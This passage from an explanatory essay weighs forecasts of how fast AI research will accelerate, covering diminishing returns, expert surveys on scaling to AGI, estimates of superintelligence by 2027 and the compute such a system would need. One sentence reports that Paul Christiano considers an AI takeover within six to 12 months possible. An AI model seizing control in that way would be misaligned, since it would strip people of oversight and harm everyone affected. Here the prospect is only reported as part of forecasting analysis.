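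The evidence for diminishing returns still stands. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, find that progress has accelerated even though each unit of it costs more. Both can be true because spending has grown faster than the cost per unit. Garicano and Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI's progress in AI research to follow its progress in mathematics, where it went from failing at four-digit sums to solving famous problems within a few years. He argues that in both fields it helps to keep trying many promising ideas. The comparison works for research that a program can check with little compute. But a proof needs no further experiment once a computer has verified it, while a new training method may need a compute-intensive run before anyone knows whether it works on a large model.

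### What forecasters were asked

In 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked researchers whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and most called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely". This gives critics only limited expert support, because the question covered only current approaches and nothing beyond AGI. Respondents might have said no because of the cost, or because current methods lack some ability that more spending would not provide, and they might still expect new methods to succeed.

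After METR's review, Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a superintelligence able to automate all AI research was somewhat less than 50% likely to arrive in 2027. He presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, which implies that its forecast was higher. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and considers an AI takeover within six to 12 months possible. Mowshowitz warns against treating 2027 as the baseline, because small changes in the rate of acceleration move the date a great deal.

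These questions do not cover how much computation superintelligence would need, but an early arrival date implies an upper limit. The largest data centre planned for 2027 would be about a third larger than Colossus 2. At the same utilization, it could perform somewhat less than 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. Anyone who expects superintelligence in 2027 from a training run at a single site must therefore believe that about 10^28 FLOP is enough with that year's methods. If superintelligence does not arrive in 2027, that belief will seem less plausible, but a system that needs a hundred times as much computation would still be within the range that Epoch considered possible for 2030.
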